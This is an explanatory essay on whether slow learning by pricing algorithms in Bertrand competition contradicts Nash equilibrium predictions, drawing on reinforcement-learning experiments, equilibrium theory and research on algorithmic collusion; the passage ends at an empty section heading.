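# Does slow learning contradict game theory's equilibrium predictions?

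## The claim about slow convergence and the pricing game it came from

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Each participant, called a player, has a payoff, a number such as a profit, for every combination of choices. The best-known tool in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by switching alone. Around 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, provided the players may randomise. Economists use Nash equilibria to predict prices, bids and the flow of traffic.

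Researchers now also test learning programs in such games. In simple pricing games the programs often reach the equilibrium price, but some need a hundred thousand rounds or more, and some are still above it when the experimenter stops the run. These results may make equilibrium look like the wrong prediction, but a group of energy-market researchers argues that slowness is not evidence against game theory. Their argument has two parts, one much easier to defend than the other.

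### Two sellers and an undercutting argument

Two sellers, A and B, offer an identical good. Buyers want 50 units and buy from whichever seller charges less; if the prices are equal, the sellers split the sales. Either seller could supply all 50 units alone. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of supplying one more unit, is always 20. This game is called Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who sketched it in 1883 in a review of a book by the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot.

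Suppose both sellers charge 60. Each sells 25 units, makes 40 on each, and earns 1,000. If A cuts its price to 59, it sells all 50 units and earns 1,950, while B earns nothing. B's best response, the choice that earns a player the most given what the other is doing, is now a price just below 59. At 58, B takes the whole market and earns 1,900. A then cuts to 57, and the price keeps falling in this way.

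The same temptation exists at every shared price above 20. If both sellers charge p, each earns 25 × (p − 20), and a seller who charges slightly less earns almost twice that. The undercutting stops when both charge 20. Each then earns zero, but neither gains by switching alone, because a higher price would sell nothing and a lower one would sell 50 units at a loss. No other pair of prices is an equilibrium. For instance, if one seller charges 20 and the other charges more, the cheaper seller could raise its price a little and still win every buyer. The equilibrium price in basic Bertrand competition is therefore the marginal cost.

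Sellers who have to find this price by trial and error have less incentive to undercut each other as prices approach cost. The gain from undercutting is nearly 1,000 when both sellers charge 60, about 25 when they charge 21, and about 2.5 when they charge 20.10. At the equilibrium, where both charge 20, that incentive is gone, and a seller would lose nothing by moving to 35 because it earns zero either way.

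The chain of price cuts is also a teaching device. In Bertrand's game, the two sellers each name one price, once, at the same time. The successive cuts are steps in an argument for why no other pair of prices is an equilibrium, not price changes over days or weeks. Simulations add time by having players repeat the game many times, and the single round they repeat is called the stage game.

### Why a learning agent needs many rounds

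A learning agent here is a program that sets a price, receives a profit, adjusts, and sets the next price. A person who knows the rules can work out the answer of 20 in a few lines, but the agent typically isn't given the rules and has to find the answer from the profits it receives.

In one round, the agent learns what one price earned against whatever its rival happened to charge. To learn about other prices, it has to charge them, including prices that look worse than the one that currently looks best. Trying such prices in order to learn about them is called exploration. It costs profit, but an agent that explores too little can settle on a price because it never tested a better one.

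The rival makes learning harder because it is learning too. What a price of 45 earned a thousand rounds ago is a poor guide to what it earns now if the other seller has since moved from 50 to 40. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Finds Bayes–Nash Equilibrium in Competitive Newsvendor Problems*, Köck, Pieroth and Bichler (2026) write that independent learners change each other's environment, and their play may converge, cycle or diverge. Convergence means that play, or its running average, gets as close as one likes to an equilibrium and stays that close. No finite run can fully establish that it will stay there, so experimenters settle for a tolerance and a stopping time.

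### The experiment

The claim about slow convergence comes from work on electricity auctions. Christoph Graf, an economist at New York University and Stanford, and three colleagues in Vienna, Viktor Zobernig, Johannes Schmidt and Claude Klöckl, posted *Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria* in April 2021. A revised version, Graf, Zobernig and colleagues (2023), appeared in *Computational Economics*. The researchers wanted to know whether a modern learning algorithm could find the equilibrium of a uniform price auction, in which the auctioneer accepts the cheapest offers until they cover demand and pays every accepted seller the same price. When each seller can cover all of demand alone, this auction reduces to Bertrand's game. They regarded solving that case correctly as a minimum requirement for trusting the algorithm.

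Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, gives each agent two neural networks. The "actor" outputs a price, and the "critic" uses past prices and profits to estimate how much a price will earn. Training adjusts the actor towards prices with higher estimates. The agent adds random noise to the actor's price to keep trying alternatives, and it retrains on random samples of stored past rounds.

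As above, the sellers each had a cost of 20 and a capacity of 50, demand was 50, and offers were capped at 100. Each run lasted a fixed number of rounds (called episodes in the paper), usually 20,000 or 100,000, whether or not prices had settled. Graf and colleagues then averaged the last 5,000 offers and counted the run as converged if the average differed from the predicted price by no more than two standard deviations of the smallest noise.

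The agents did reach marginal-cost pricing, and all 100 two-seller runs got there within 100,000 rounds. When one seller had a cost of 0 and the other a cost of 20, 17 of 20 runs converged to a price of 20. Theory predicts this, because the lower-cost seller only has to price just under its rival's cost.

The trouble was that some runs took roughly 100,000 rounds, which is more than eleven years in an auction held once an hour. In the main version of the experiment, demand was 70, so neither seller could serve everyone. Well-tuned runs of that version took no more than 20,000 rounds, but they also had an easier target, since that game has a range of equilibrium prices.

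Much of the delay came from the size of the memory. For three memory sizes Graf and colleagues ran ten identical simulations and plotted the fastest. They also tried two much smaller memories.

| Past rounds kept in memory | How the two sellers approached a price of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | More than 100,000 rounds, even in the fastest run |
| 5,000 | About 50,000 rounds in the fastest run |
| 500 | About 20,000 rounds in the fastest run |
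| 256 or 129 | Quick arrival, but prices did not reliably stay there |

Graf and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the agents' memory contains. Early in a run, both agents earn good money at high prices. A large memory keeps those early rounds in the training samples long after the rival has changed its prices, so the agents undercut each other only marginally and prices fall very slowly. (A fall from the cap of 100 to 20, spread over 100,000 rounds, is less than a thousandth of a price unit per round.) A very small memory soon loses the record of what happened to sellers who left the equilibrium, and the agents begin to move away from it again.

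Convergence also depended on how quickly the noise decayed. After each round, the algorithm multiplies the amount of random noise by a factor slightly below one. A factor of 0.999, which halves the noise about every 700 rounds, gave the fastest convergence. With 0.9, the noise halves about every seven rounds, so exploration ends almost immediately. With 0.99999, the noise takes about 69,000 rounds to halve, and the agents' prices stayed random.

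The game and its equilibrium stayed the same throughout these tests, but changing one setting of the learner changed the time to reach equilibrium by a factor of five or more. That is good evidence that the slowness came largely from the learner, though the fastest of ten runs is a weak statistic that doesn't show how long a typical run took. "Roughly 100,000" also understates the time at the worst setting, where even the fastest run took longer than that.

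With more sellers, a smaller share of runs reached the equilibrium. The equilibrium price stays at 20 however many identical sellers there are, provided each can serve the whole market. With three sellers, 95 of 100 runs reached it within 100,000 rounds. With five sellers, 1 of 20 did, and with seven, none did. In the seven-seller runs, on average five agents had settled on their best response while two kept fluctuating. Graf and colleagues see a trend towards the equilibrium even in these unfinished runs. They may well be right, but these runs alone can't show whether more rounds would have been enough.

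### The remark and its two parts

Graf and colleagues argue that even extremely slow convergence contradicts none of game theory's fundamental predictions, because the theory does not predict how players will find an equilibrium, or how fast. It predicts only that "eventually players ought to arrive and remain within equilibrium". On this view, a price that is still falling slowly after 100,000 rounds does not show that the theory is wrong. Some equilibria may be slow to learn, even when the theoretical case for them is well known.

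This combines a silence about speed with a promise of eventual arrival. The two need separate judgement, because they rest on different grounds.

Nash equilibrium is defined by strategies and payoffs. The definition does not include rounds, starting prices or learning rules, so it gives no prediction about speed, and reaching equilibrium after 100,000 rounds conflicts with it no more than reaching it after 100. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) models two firms that hand pricing to algorithms, which reach the competitive equilibrium whatever learning rates the firms choose. The rates still matter a great deal to the firms, because they earn profits while prices fall toward equilibrium.

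The definition of equilibrium also doesn't imply that players will reach one. An equilibrium is a point that no player wants to be the only one to leave once everyone is there. Two sellers who start at 60 and 75 are not there, and whether they ever will be depends on how they adjust their prices, which the definition doesn't specify. Earlier in their paper, Graf and colleagues make a weaker claim, that a single equilibrium without randomisation is regarded as strong evidence that players will eventually reach it, which is not a prediction that they must.

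*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) points out that the question of whether learning players reach a Nash equilibrium is as old as the concept itself. The question is still only partly answered. Little is known about which features of a Bertrand market would guarantee convergence, and each assumption about demand creates a different game that may behave differently. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) treats it as well known that learning agents do not always reach an equilibrium.

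The claim has better support in the simple game with identical goods. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) studies a family of learning algorithms that set prices without looking at past prices. One of them is Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The paper proves that, in a class of games that includes Bertrand competition, only the Nash equilibrium is stable in the long run for these algorithms, although simulated agents reach it after a severe delay. This is close to what Graf and colleagues claimed, but the theorem covers only this family of algorithms, and their neural-network agents are a different kind of learner.

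Simulations give similar results, with exceptions. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), standard learning algorithms played one another at Bertrand pricing for ten million rounds. Most ended at the competitive price, but some still had not reached it. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) reports a guarantee that its algorithm eventually converges, and separately reports that it does so in reasonable time in a simulated Bertrand market. The paper is right to separate these claims. The definition of equilibrium doesn't specify how fast players reach it, and showing that a particular learner reaches it at all takes a theorem or an experiment about that learner.

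To judge a particular run, an analyst has to state what equilibrium predicts for the game the agents actually played, measure how far their play is from that prediction, and work out how long such learners should need to reach it. The analyst can then try to tell whether the run is slow, stuck, or would never reach equilibrium.

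## What an equilibrium prediction says about time

Slow learning can count against game theory only if the theory predicted faster learning. Such a prediction would most naturally appear in the definition of equilibrium, which Nash set out in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950).

For the two sellers, write A(x, y) for seller A's profit when A charges x and B charges y, and B(x, y) for seller B's profit at the same prices. A pair of prices (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium if

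- A(a, b) ≥ A(x, b) for every price x, and
- B(a, b) ≥ B(a, y) for every price y.

The pair (20, 20) meets both conditions, and neither condition contains a variable for time.

Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, turn the definition into a test that strategies pass if no player would want to reconsider after everyone announced them at the same moment. Two sellers who both announce 20 pass. If they announce 60 and 75 instead, they fail, but the test doesn't show what they would announce next or how many more announcements they would need to pass.

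Time does appear when an analyst treats the whole series of rounds as one large game. A strategy is then a plan for every round, such as "charge 60 until my rival undercuts me, then charge 20 forever", and an equilibrium is a pair of such plans. But the players follow those plans from the first round, so even this definition includes no period in which they are still searching for a plan.

Any prediction about timing therefore comes from a further claim about why players would be at an equilibrium. Four such claims are in use, and slow learning affects them differently.

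| What the equilibrium is taken to be | What follows about time | What a slow approach does to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The result of reasoning | Players are there from round one | Contradicts it, if the players knew the game and reasoned as assumed |
| The long-run result of learning | If play settles, it settles there, at no particular date | Nothing by itself |
| A benchmark or a piece of advice | Nothing | Nothing |
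| A guaranteed destination | Arrival is certain but has no date | Nothing by itself, but the guarantee needs a theorem about the learning rule |

### Players who reason their way to the price

Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis gave two accounts of why people might play an equilibrium, both of which he left out of his published papers. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) reproduces the key passages. In one account, rational players who know the whole game play it once. Nash reasoned that a rational prediction of their behaviour should be unique, that the players should be able to work it out and use it, and that knowing it should not give anyone a reason to act against it. Only an equilibrium meets the last requirement. Nash called this a "rationalistic and idealizing interpretation".

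This account predicts that both sellers charge 20 in round one, because they have nothing to learn. If two firms knew each other's costs and the demand, cared only about the current round, and still charged 45 after 100,000 rounds, the account would be wrong about them.

It would be harder to say which of its assumptions had failed, because the reasoning is long. Suppose prices are whole numbers up to 100. A price of 99 never earns less than 100 and sometimes earns more, so a sensible seller drops 100. Once each seller is sure that the other has dropped 100, the same comparison removes 99, then 98, and so on. Getting down to 21 takes 79 eliminations, and each one depends on confidence that the rival has made all the earlier ones. (The procedure stops at 21 because a price of 20 can never earn anything. With whole-number prices, 21 is an equilibrium too.)

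Mailath (1997), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, objects that this kind of elimination requires an implausible degree of rationality and knowledge about other people's rationality. Mailath suspects that everyone accepts such reasoning in a game with two moves, but many researchers distrust it in longer games, although the logic is the same.

Even in a short game, rationality may not be enough to reach an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) point out in *Learning and Equilibrium* that players can all be rational, and all know it, and still fail to reach one, because nothing makes their expectations match. In Mailath's example, a team's output depends on its least hard-working member. Bruce works hard because he expects everyone else to, while Sheila does the minimum because she expects everyone else to do that. Both are acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs.

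This account does not apply to the agents in the electricity-auction experiment, which did not know the demand or each other's costs and found prices by trial and error. Their slowness is therefore no evidence against a claim about players who know the game and reason it through. *Evolution and the low road to Nash*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, also grants in its discussion with readers that showing agents of limited rationality sometimes fail to converge does not refute the claim that highly rational ones would. By the same logic, the agents that did reach 20 are no evidence for the reasoning account.

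### Populations that learn from experience

In Nash's other account, which he called "mass action", the participants need not know the structure of the game or be able to reason it through. They only "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages of the various pure strategies". A pure strategy is one definite choice, such as a price of 59.

When the account is applied to pricing, each of the two positions in the market has a large population of sellers, and one seller is drawn at random from each population every round. Nash supposed that every price has a stable average frequency in each population. If the sellers learn what each price earns against those frequencies, they will charge only the prices that earn the most. The frequencies are then best responses to each other, so they form an equilibrium.

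This argument includes no time limit for reaching equilibrium, so an approach that takes 100,000 rounds does not contradict it. Nash assumed stable frequencies, which means he assumed that behaviour had already settled, and he showed where it must have settled. He left open whether and when it would settle.

Later results have the same conditional form. In Kuhn and colleagues' seminar, Jörgen Weibull considered populations that shift towards strategies with above-average earnings by copying strategies already in use. If every strategy is in use at the start and the process approaches a limit, that limit is a Nash equilibrium. The limit may not be an equilibrium if some strategies are missing at the start. Sellers who all charge 60 and only copy one another, for example, will stay at 60 because none of them has seen what 59 earns.

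Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein proved a similar theorem about natural selection. Selten said that the process, "if it converges at all, must converge to Nash equilibrium", and compared it to a streetcar that may wait at temporary stops before it reaches the terminal. Someone who observes the process only at a temporary stop could easily mistake that stop for the final outcome.

Mailath compares learning with three other justifications for equilibrium and judges it the least problematic.

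- Players might talk beforehand and agree on an equilibrium, but they may have no chance to talk, or may want different agreements.
- If everyone knew a theory that uniquely predicted play, it would have to predict an equilibrium. But whether such a theory exists is exactly what is in dispute.
- One way of playing might be obvious to everyone, as stopping at a red light is. Mailath points out that past experience is often what makes it obvious, so this justification leans on learning too.

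The argument that learning leads to equilibrium is by contradiction. Suppose a population whose environment has stopped changing settles on behaviour that is not an equilibrium. Someone in it then has a better strategy available and should eventually notice and switch, so the population had not settled. As Mailath acknowledges, this assumes that somebody might think of trying the better strategy. Mailath concludes that, in a range of settings, agents "(eventually)" play an equilibrium, with the parentheses in the original.

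Fudenberg and Levine base their case on laboratory experiments, in which play after several rounds is often much closer to equilibrium than play in the first round, as one would expect if people learn to play the equilibrium. *Whither Game Theory?* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2016) uses the everyday example of rush-hour traffic, which is in equilibrium when no driver could save time by taking another route. Commuters can't work out that pattern by reasoning about what millions of others will do, but they can try the side streets and find them no faster.

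In their 2009 review, Fudenberg and Levine also decline to explain equilibrium by assuming that players choose their learning rules in equilibrium, as moves in a larger game. That assumption would leave unexplained how the players reached the larger equilibrium. The models in the review therefore usually include some players whose learning rules are not the best possible replies to everyone else's. Fudenberg and Levine ask only that no obvious and simple rule would do better.

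It would be a mistake to apply all this to two pricing algorithms without adjustment.

Mailath warns that models of this kind do not suit small numbers of agents. In Nash's large populations, a seller is unlikely to meet the same rival again soon, so it has no reason to set today's price to influence that rival tomorrow. Two algorithms that face each other in every round do influence each other, so they could learn an equilibrium of the whole series of rounds, possibly with high prices, instead of the equilibrium of a single round.

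Supporters of the learning account also admit that it explains little about how long learning takes. In the 2016 essay, Fudenberg and Levine write that "not enough is known about the speed of learning", and that convergence is sometimes too slow for anyone to observe. They give the example of the US Federal Reserve, which by their account took four decades to discard the belief that a little more inflation would permanently lower unemployment. Airline passengers, in their other example, changed much faster. For decades passengers had sat quietly through hijackings, as official advice told them to, but on September 11, 2001, those on United Airlines Flight 93 learned by telephone about the other hijacked planes and attacked their hijackers 29 minutes after the hijacking began. Formal learning models suggest that such a change should take some time, and Fudenberg and Levine attribute the discrepancy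 to people being sophisticated in ways that are hard to model.

### Equilibrium as advice or as a benchmark

Some uses of equilibrium involve no forecast. Holt and Roth consider an adviser who tells every player what to do. If the advice is not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to ignore it if the others follow it. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1994) similarly defines an equilibrium as an outcome from which no player has an incentive to deviate when someone recommends it to all of them.

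No learning run can count against this, because the advice is about what players should do, not what they will do. But the advice is good for each player only if the others follow it too, which matters while players are still learning. If B is still charging 50, A earns nothing by charging 20 but 1,450 by charging 49, so an adviser working only for A would recommend 49.

An equilibrium can also serve as a benchmark for behaviour that differs from it. Holt and Roth argue that it is useful even when it predicts badly, because it then reveals a conflict between individual incentives and other motives. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. People in experiments often cooperate to some degree anyway, and the equilibrium still helps to explain why their cooperation is hard to maintain.

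The sellers' observed price of 35 is a markup of 15 over the benchmark of 20, and that markup is meaningful whether the price is falling, rising or stuck. But an economist who uses an equilibrium model to forecast prices after a merger can't defend the model as only a benchmark when prices turn out differently.

### What a guarantee of arrival needs

This discussion started with Graf and colleagues' remark that players ought eventually to arrive at equilibrium and stay there. They claim that play does settle, whereas the learning account only predicts where play ends up if it settles.

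That promise is hard to reconcile with their own statement, in *Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria*, that reinforcement learning algorithms "can by design give no guarantee or certificate of optimality". The definition of equilibrium doesn't provide that guarantee either.

Having only one equilibrium doesn't guarantee that players will play it. Mailath's reason is that a unique equilibrium can leave every player with no more than they could have secured by playing something else. This partly applies to the sellers, who earn zero at the equilibrium and can each be sure of at least zero by charging any price of 20 or more.

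*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, a 1993 paper by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, proves a theorem that gives a real guarantee. In its model, a fixed group of players repeats a game forever and sees everything that has happened so far. Each player knows its own payoffs but not necessarily the others'. Each starts with a probabilistic belief about the others' plans and updates it by Bayes' rule as the rounds go by. Given that belief, each player chooses the plan that earns it the most, counting later payoffs for less than earlier ones.

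The theorem requires every player's starting beliefs to give positive probability to any event that has positive probability under the plans the players actually follow. A simpler sufficient condition is the "grain of truth": each player gives some weight, however small, to the plans the others are actually following. Under either condition, with probability one, play eventually comes as close as one likes to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game and stays that close.

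The proof assumes that no player has ruled out the truth, so each player's forecasts gradually approach the real probabilities as evidence accumulates. Each player is already choosing its best plan given its forecasts. Once the forecasts are nearly right, each plan is nearly a best response to what the others are really doing, so the plans form an approximate equilibrium.

The theorem gives no fixed number of rounds for learning, because the grain-of-truth condition allows any starting weight above zero on the true theory. Suppose that in each round B charges 59 with probability 0.6 and 60 otherwise. A considers only this theory and its reverse, in which B charges 60 with probability 0.6, and gives the true one a weight of one in a thousand. Every 59 multiplies A's odds on the true theory by 1.5, and every 60 divides them by 1.5. Five rounds contain on average three 59s and two 60s, which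 together multiply the odds by 1.5, so A needs about 85 rounds to consider the two theories equally likely. With a starting weight of one in a million, A needs about 170 rounds. With a weight of zero, which the condition rules out, A would never consider them equally likely.

The theorem does not support Graf and colleagues' remark, for three reasons. Their agents do not form beliefs about a rival's plan or choose the best plan given those beliefs. The theorem concerns an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the price in such an equilibrium need not be 20. And the condition on beliefs is harder to meet than it looks. The economist John Nachbar showed in 1997 that, for a broad class of repeated games and beliefs, players who respond optimally to their beliefs choose plans that their opponents' beliefs do not prepare them to predict.

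### A prediction without a deadline

Critics can fairly object that no finite run can contradict the prediction that the price will "eventually" reach 20. If it is still 45 after 100,000 rounds, or even ten million, it may reach 20 later.

The objection also matters in practice. A regulator who expected prices of 20 in an hourly auction could be wrong every year for a decade even if the claim about eventual convergence were true.

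Fudenberg and Levine's 2016 essay contains a partial answer. They argue that a theory made to explain a single fact can't be tested, whereas one that covers many games can fail in many ways. That is a good defence of equilibrium theory as a whole, but it doesn't help someone looking at one slow run. Three other replies do help with that case.

One reply is to add a learning model that supplies a rate. Prices take 80 rounds to fall from 100 to 20 if sellers undercut by one unit each round, and 80,000 if they undercut by a thousandth of a unit. Either model gives a deadline that a run can miss. But when a run misses it, the analyst can discard the learning model and keep the equilibrium, so the run never tests the equilibrium on its own. The learning model also has to be fixed before the run, because an analyst who picks it afterward can find one slow enough to fit. Laboratory data offer limited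 protection against this, since the 2009 review cites a finding that they have little power to distinguish rival learning models.

One way to test an equilibrium is to disturb the players and see whether they return to it. Mailath's example is a large population of traders who meet in pairs to divide gains of 4. Two cautious traders get 2 each. When a bold trader meets a cautious one, the bold trader gets 3 and the cautious one gets 1. Two bold traders fail to agree and get nothing. In equilibrium, half the population is bold. If newcomers raise that share to 60 percent, bold traders earn 1.2 on average and cautious ones earn 1.4, so traders drift back towards caution. This prediction is about what happens next, so an experimenter can check it without waiting for the long run.

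Bertrand's game is a harder case. If something pushes A from 20 to 35, A loses nothing and has no immediate reason to come back, while B can now earn 700 by moving up to 34. The disturbance therefore raises prices before undercutting starts again. The test also checks only whether players stay near an equilibrium once they are there, so an experimenter whose agents never reached it would have to start them at 20. The result can also depend on the learner. In the electricity-auction experiment, the agents with the smallest memories reached 20 quickly and then began to move away.

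Holt and Roth note that learning models can explain whether prices approach equilibrium from above or from below. If cost and the equilibrium price are both 20, sellers who charge 60 should cut their prices, and sellers who charge 10 should raise theirs because they lose money on every unit. An experimenter can test this by starting some runs above cost and others below it. Prices that move towards 20 from both sides are much better evidence for the prediction than prices that only fall from above. If prices rise steadily from 40 to 60, something is wrong with the prediction or with the learner.

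Even if this reply is right, the direction in which prices move does not establish where they will end up. A price that falls by less in each successive thousand rounds could be approaching 20, or it could level off at 25, and in some games learners circle an equilibrium without settling on it. The expected direction also depends on assuming that sellers move towards more profitable prices, which is a simple learning model and not part of the definition of equilibrium.

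## Finding which equilibrium the agents should reach

Two sellers who start at a price of 60 should end at their marginal cost of 20 only if they can charge any price, each can supply every buyer, they care only about the current round, and their learning rule leads to a Nash equilibrium rather than a looser kind of equilibrium. If one of these conditions fails and an analyst still uses 20 as the target, a run that has already reached its equilibrium can look slow. In all four cases below, marginal cost is, or may be, too low a target. The gap can be one cent or the whole distance to the highest price allowed.

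### Prices that move in steps

The undercutting argument relies on tiny price cuts, but many simulated sellers choose from a fixed list of prices, called a grid, and shops cannot cut by less than a cent. Suppose cost is 0, buyers want one unit in total, tied sellers split the sale, and prices move in steps of 0.01.

| Both sellers charge | Each earns | A seller who cuts by 0.01 earns |
|---|---|---|
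| 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.02 |

When both sellers charge the same price, neither gains by raising it, because the more expensive seller sells nothing, so only cuts matter. At 0.02, a one-step cut doubles a seller's sales and halves its margin, which leaves its profit unchanged. At 0.03, a one-step cut raises its profit. In general, sellers n steps above cost earn n/2 steps each, and a seller who cuts by one step earns n − 1, which is more only if n is above 2. Unequal prices are never an equilibrium. If the cheaper seller charges 0, it could earn something by raising its price, and if it charges more than 0, the other seller could earn something by matching it.

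The game therefore has three equilibria, in which both sellers charge 0, both charge 0.01, or both charge 0.02. Graf and colleagues point out that Bertrand games have two or three equilibria when prices lie on a grid, depending on the grid, but only one when prices are continuous.

A one-cent price step hardly matters, but simulations often use much coarser grids. With a cost of 20 and steps of 5, both sellers charging 30 is an equilibrium, since each earns 250 and would still earn 250 after cutting its price to 25. A run that settles at 30 has therefore reached an equilibrium, although the price is 50 percent above cost.

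The highest equilibrium, two steps above cost, is also the most fragile. With three sellers, each gets only a third of the sale, so cutting the price by one step raises profit. With two sellers, the same cut raises profit if buyers want even slightly more at the lower price. In one market in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, demand falls as the price rises, cost is 0 and the equilibrium is 0.05, the lowest price on the grid. The paper measures prices from the highest equilibrium on the grid, so a run that ends at 0.05 is recorded as zero deviation rather than as slightly overpriced.

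### Sellers who cannot supply everyone

In the main version of the electricity-auction experiment, buyers wanted 70 units and each seller could supply only 50. Meeting demand took both sellers, so the auction paid both the higher of the two bids. The lower bidder sold 50 units and the higher bidder sold the remaining 20. Cost was still 20 and the cap on bids was still 100.

If both sellers bid their marginal cost of 20, each earns zero. Either could then raise its bid to 100, still sell the 20 units its rival cannot supply, and earn 20 × 80 = 1,600, so bidding marginal cost is not an equilibrium of this game.

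In *Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria*, Graf and colleagues find the equilibria by checking what each seller would do given the other's bid.

- Equal bids above cost fail. Each seller sells 35 units, and either could sell 50 at the same price by bidding slightly less, because the rival's bid would then set the price.
- The higher bidder sells 20 units whatever its bid, so its best high bid is the cap. It earns 1,600.
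- Its alternative is to undercut the lower bid, L. It would then sell 50 units at a price of L and earn 50 × (L − 20), which is no more than 1,600 as long as L is at most 52.
- The lower bidder sells 50 units at 100 and earns 4,000. Any other bid below 100 earns the same, and a bid of 100 earns only 2,800 because the sellers would tie.

In equilibrium, one seller bids 100 and the other bids anything up to 52. If demand D is between capacity q and 2q, the lower bid can be at most c + (P − c)(D − q)/q, where c is cost and P is the cap.

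The market price is 100 in all of these equilibria. When demand is 50, each seller can supply everyone and the equilibrium price is 20. When demand is 51, the equilibrium price is 100. The higher bidder sells one unit and earns 80, and the lower bidder must bid 21.60 or less. A small mistake about demand can therefore move the predicted price from cost to the cap.

An analyst who expected 20 here would count every successful run as a failure, and might accept a run in which both bids stayed near 20, even though either seller could gain about 1,600 by changing its bid. Averages across runs can also mislead, because either seller may end up as the high bidder. If A bids 100 in half the runs and 40 in the other half, its average bid is 70, which is not part of any equilibrium.

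Graf and colleagues tested their runs against the full range of equilibria. With the best settings, at least 99 of 100 runs reached that range within 15,000 rounds. Which equilibria the runs should reach also depends on the payment rule. If the auction paid each seller its own bid, no pair of fixed bids would be an equilibrium, because the lower bidder would want to raise its bid to just below its rival's, and the rival would then want to undercut it.

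### High prices that patient sellers can sustain

Now suppose each seller can again supply all 50 units, but both remember earlier rounds and care about later ones. Both follow the plan "charge 60 until my rival undercuts me, then charge 20 forever". A seller who keeps to the plan earns 1,000 every round, while one who undercuts slightly earns nearly 2,000 once and nothing afterwards.

Suppose a seller values each round's profit at a fraction d (the discount factor) of the previous round's profit. Keeping to the plan is then worth 1,000 + 1,000d + 1,000d² + … = 1,000/(1 − d). This is at least 2,000 when d is at least one half, so a seller that patient has no reason to undercut.

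The same patience can sustain a shared price of 30, 60 or 100, because undercutting any shared price above 20 at most doubles one round's profit and gives up the profit from all later rounds. The threat to charge 20 after someone undercuts is credible because both sellers charging 20 is an equilibrium of the single round, so neither gains by refusing to carry it out.

This is a simple case of the folk theorem. Roughly, if players are patient enough, a repeated game has equilibria that give them any achievable average payoffs, as long as each gets more than it could guarantee itself. *How language model agents reshape price competition* says the theorem describes which outcomes players can sustain but doesn't predict which one a particular learning process will reach.

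Sellers need both memory and patience for this. They must see past prices to react to a cut, and they must care about future profits for that reaction to deter them from cutting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that sellers who simply keep charging a high price, whatever their rivals do, are not in equilibrium unless that price is already an equilibrium of the single round.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known simulation of such sellers. Two Q-learning sellers chose among 15 prices, with a discount factor of 0.95, and each could see both prices from the previous round. Their goods differed slightly, so the seller with the higher price still kept some customers, and the single-round equilibrium price was about 1.47, with a cost of 1. A session ended once neither strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds,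 which took 850,000 rounds on average for settings in the middle of the range. By then the sellers' profits had risen 70 to 90 percent of the way from the single-round equilibrium level to the full monopoly level.

These sessions seem never to have reached equilibrium when judged against 1.47. Calvano and colleagues argue that they reached a different equilibrium, and they give three kinds of evidence.

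- They made the sellers less patient. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 percent, and the coarse grid alone could produce about 12. The gain was also small for sellers without memory.
- They forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller cut its price too, and prices usually returned to the old level within five to seven rounds. The cut lost money in more than 95 percent of cases.
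- They checked for equilibrium directly. In about half of the sessions, each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's in the situations that actually arose. It was rarely a best response in all the situations that could have arisen.

Later researchers confirmed the high prices but disputed the explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market. A one-round price cut was again unprofitable, in 92 percent of pairs. They then froze each seller's strategy and calculated the most profitable sequence of prices against it. That sequence earned 17.5 percent more on average, and only one pair had both sellers already playing a best response.

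At a Nash equilibrium, neither agent can gain from any alternative plan, not just from a single cut, so almost none of these pairs were at an equilibrium of the repeated game. Both results can be right. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the 2020 test, it looked for gains from one step at a time along the path of play, so it could miss a plan that leaves the path and stays off it. Their main runs also used a different stopping rule. When they retrained five pairs under the original rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to show how the 2020 sessions would have done on this test, but they give no sign that longer training removes the problem.

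Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, like Epivent and Lambin before them, also found that sellers react to a price increase as they do to a cut. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, forcing one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level made the other lower its own. A plan for punishing undercutters could include this reaction, but that would be odd. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers with partners from other training runs, 80 percent of the price premium disappeared. They argue that prices stay high because the sellers have stopped exploring and never try more profitable plans.

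The argument about Q-learning is still unsettled. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) discusses similar doubts, but it also describes how cooperation can last while the learners keep exploring, through a strategy that repeats a choice after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

A high price between patient sellers with memory could be an equilibrium of the repeated game or no equilibrium at all. The analyst has to examine the sellers' strategies as well as the price to tell which. Repeated-game strategies cannot explain high prices between sellers without memory, so if their prices stay high, there must be another reason.

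Graf and colleagues' agents were patient, with a discount factor of 0.99, and in some versions they saw the previous round's bids, so high prices could have been an equilibrium for some of them. Prices still fell to 20 in the runs where each of the two sellers could supply every buyer. This is evidence about what those learners select, not about what the theory requires.

### What low regret guarantees

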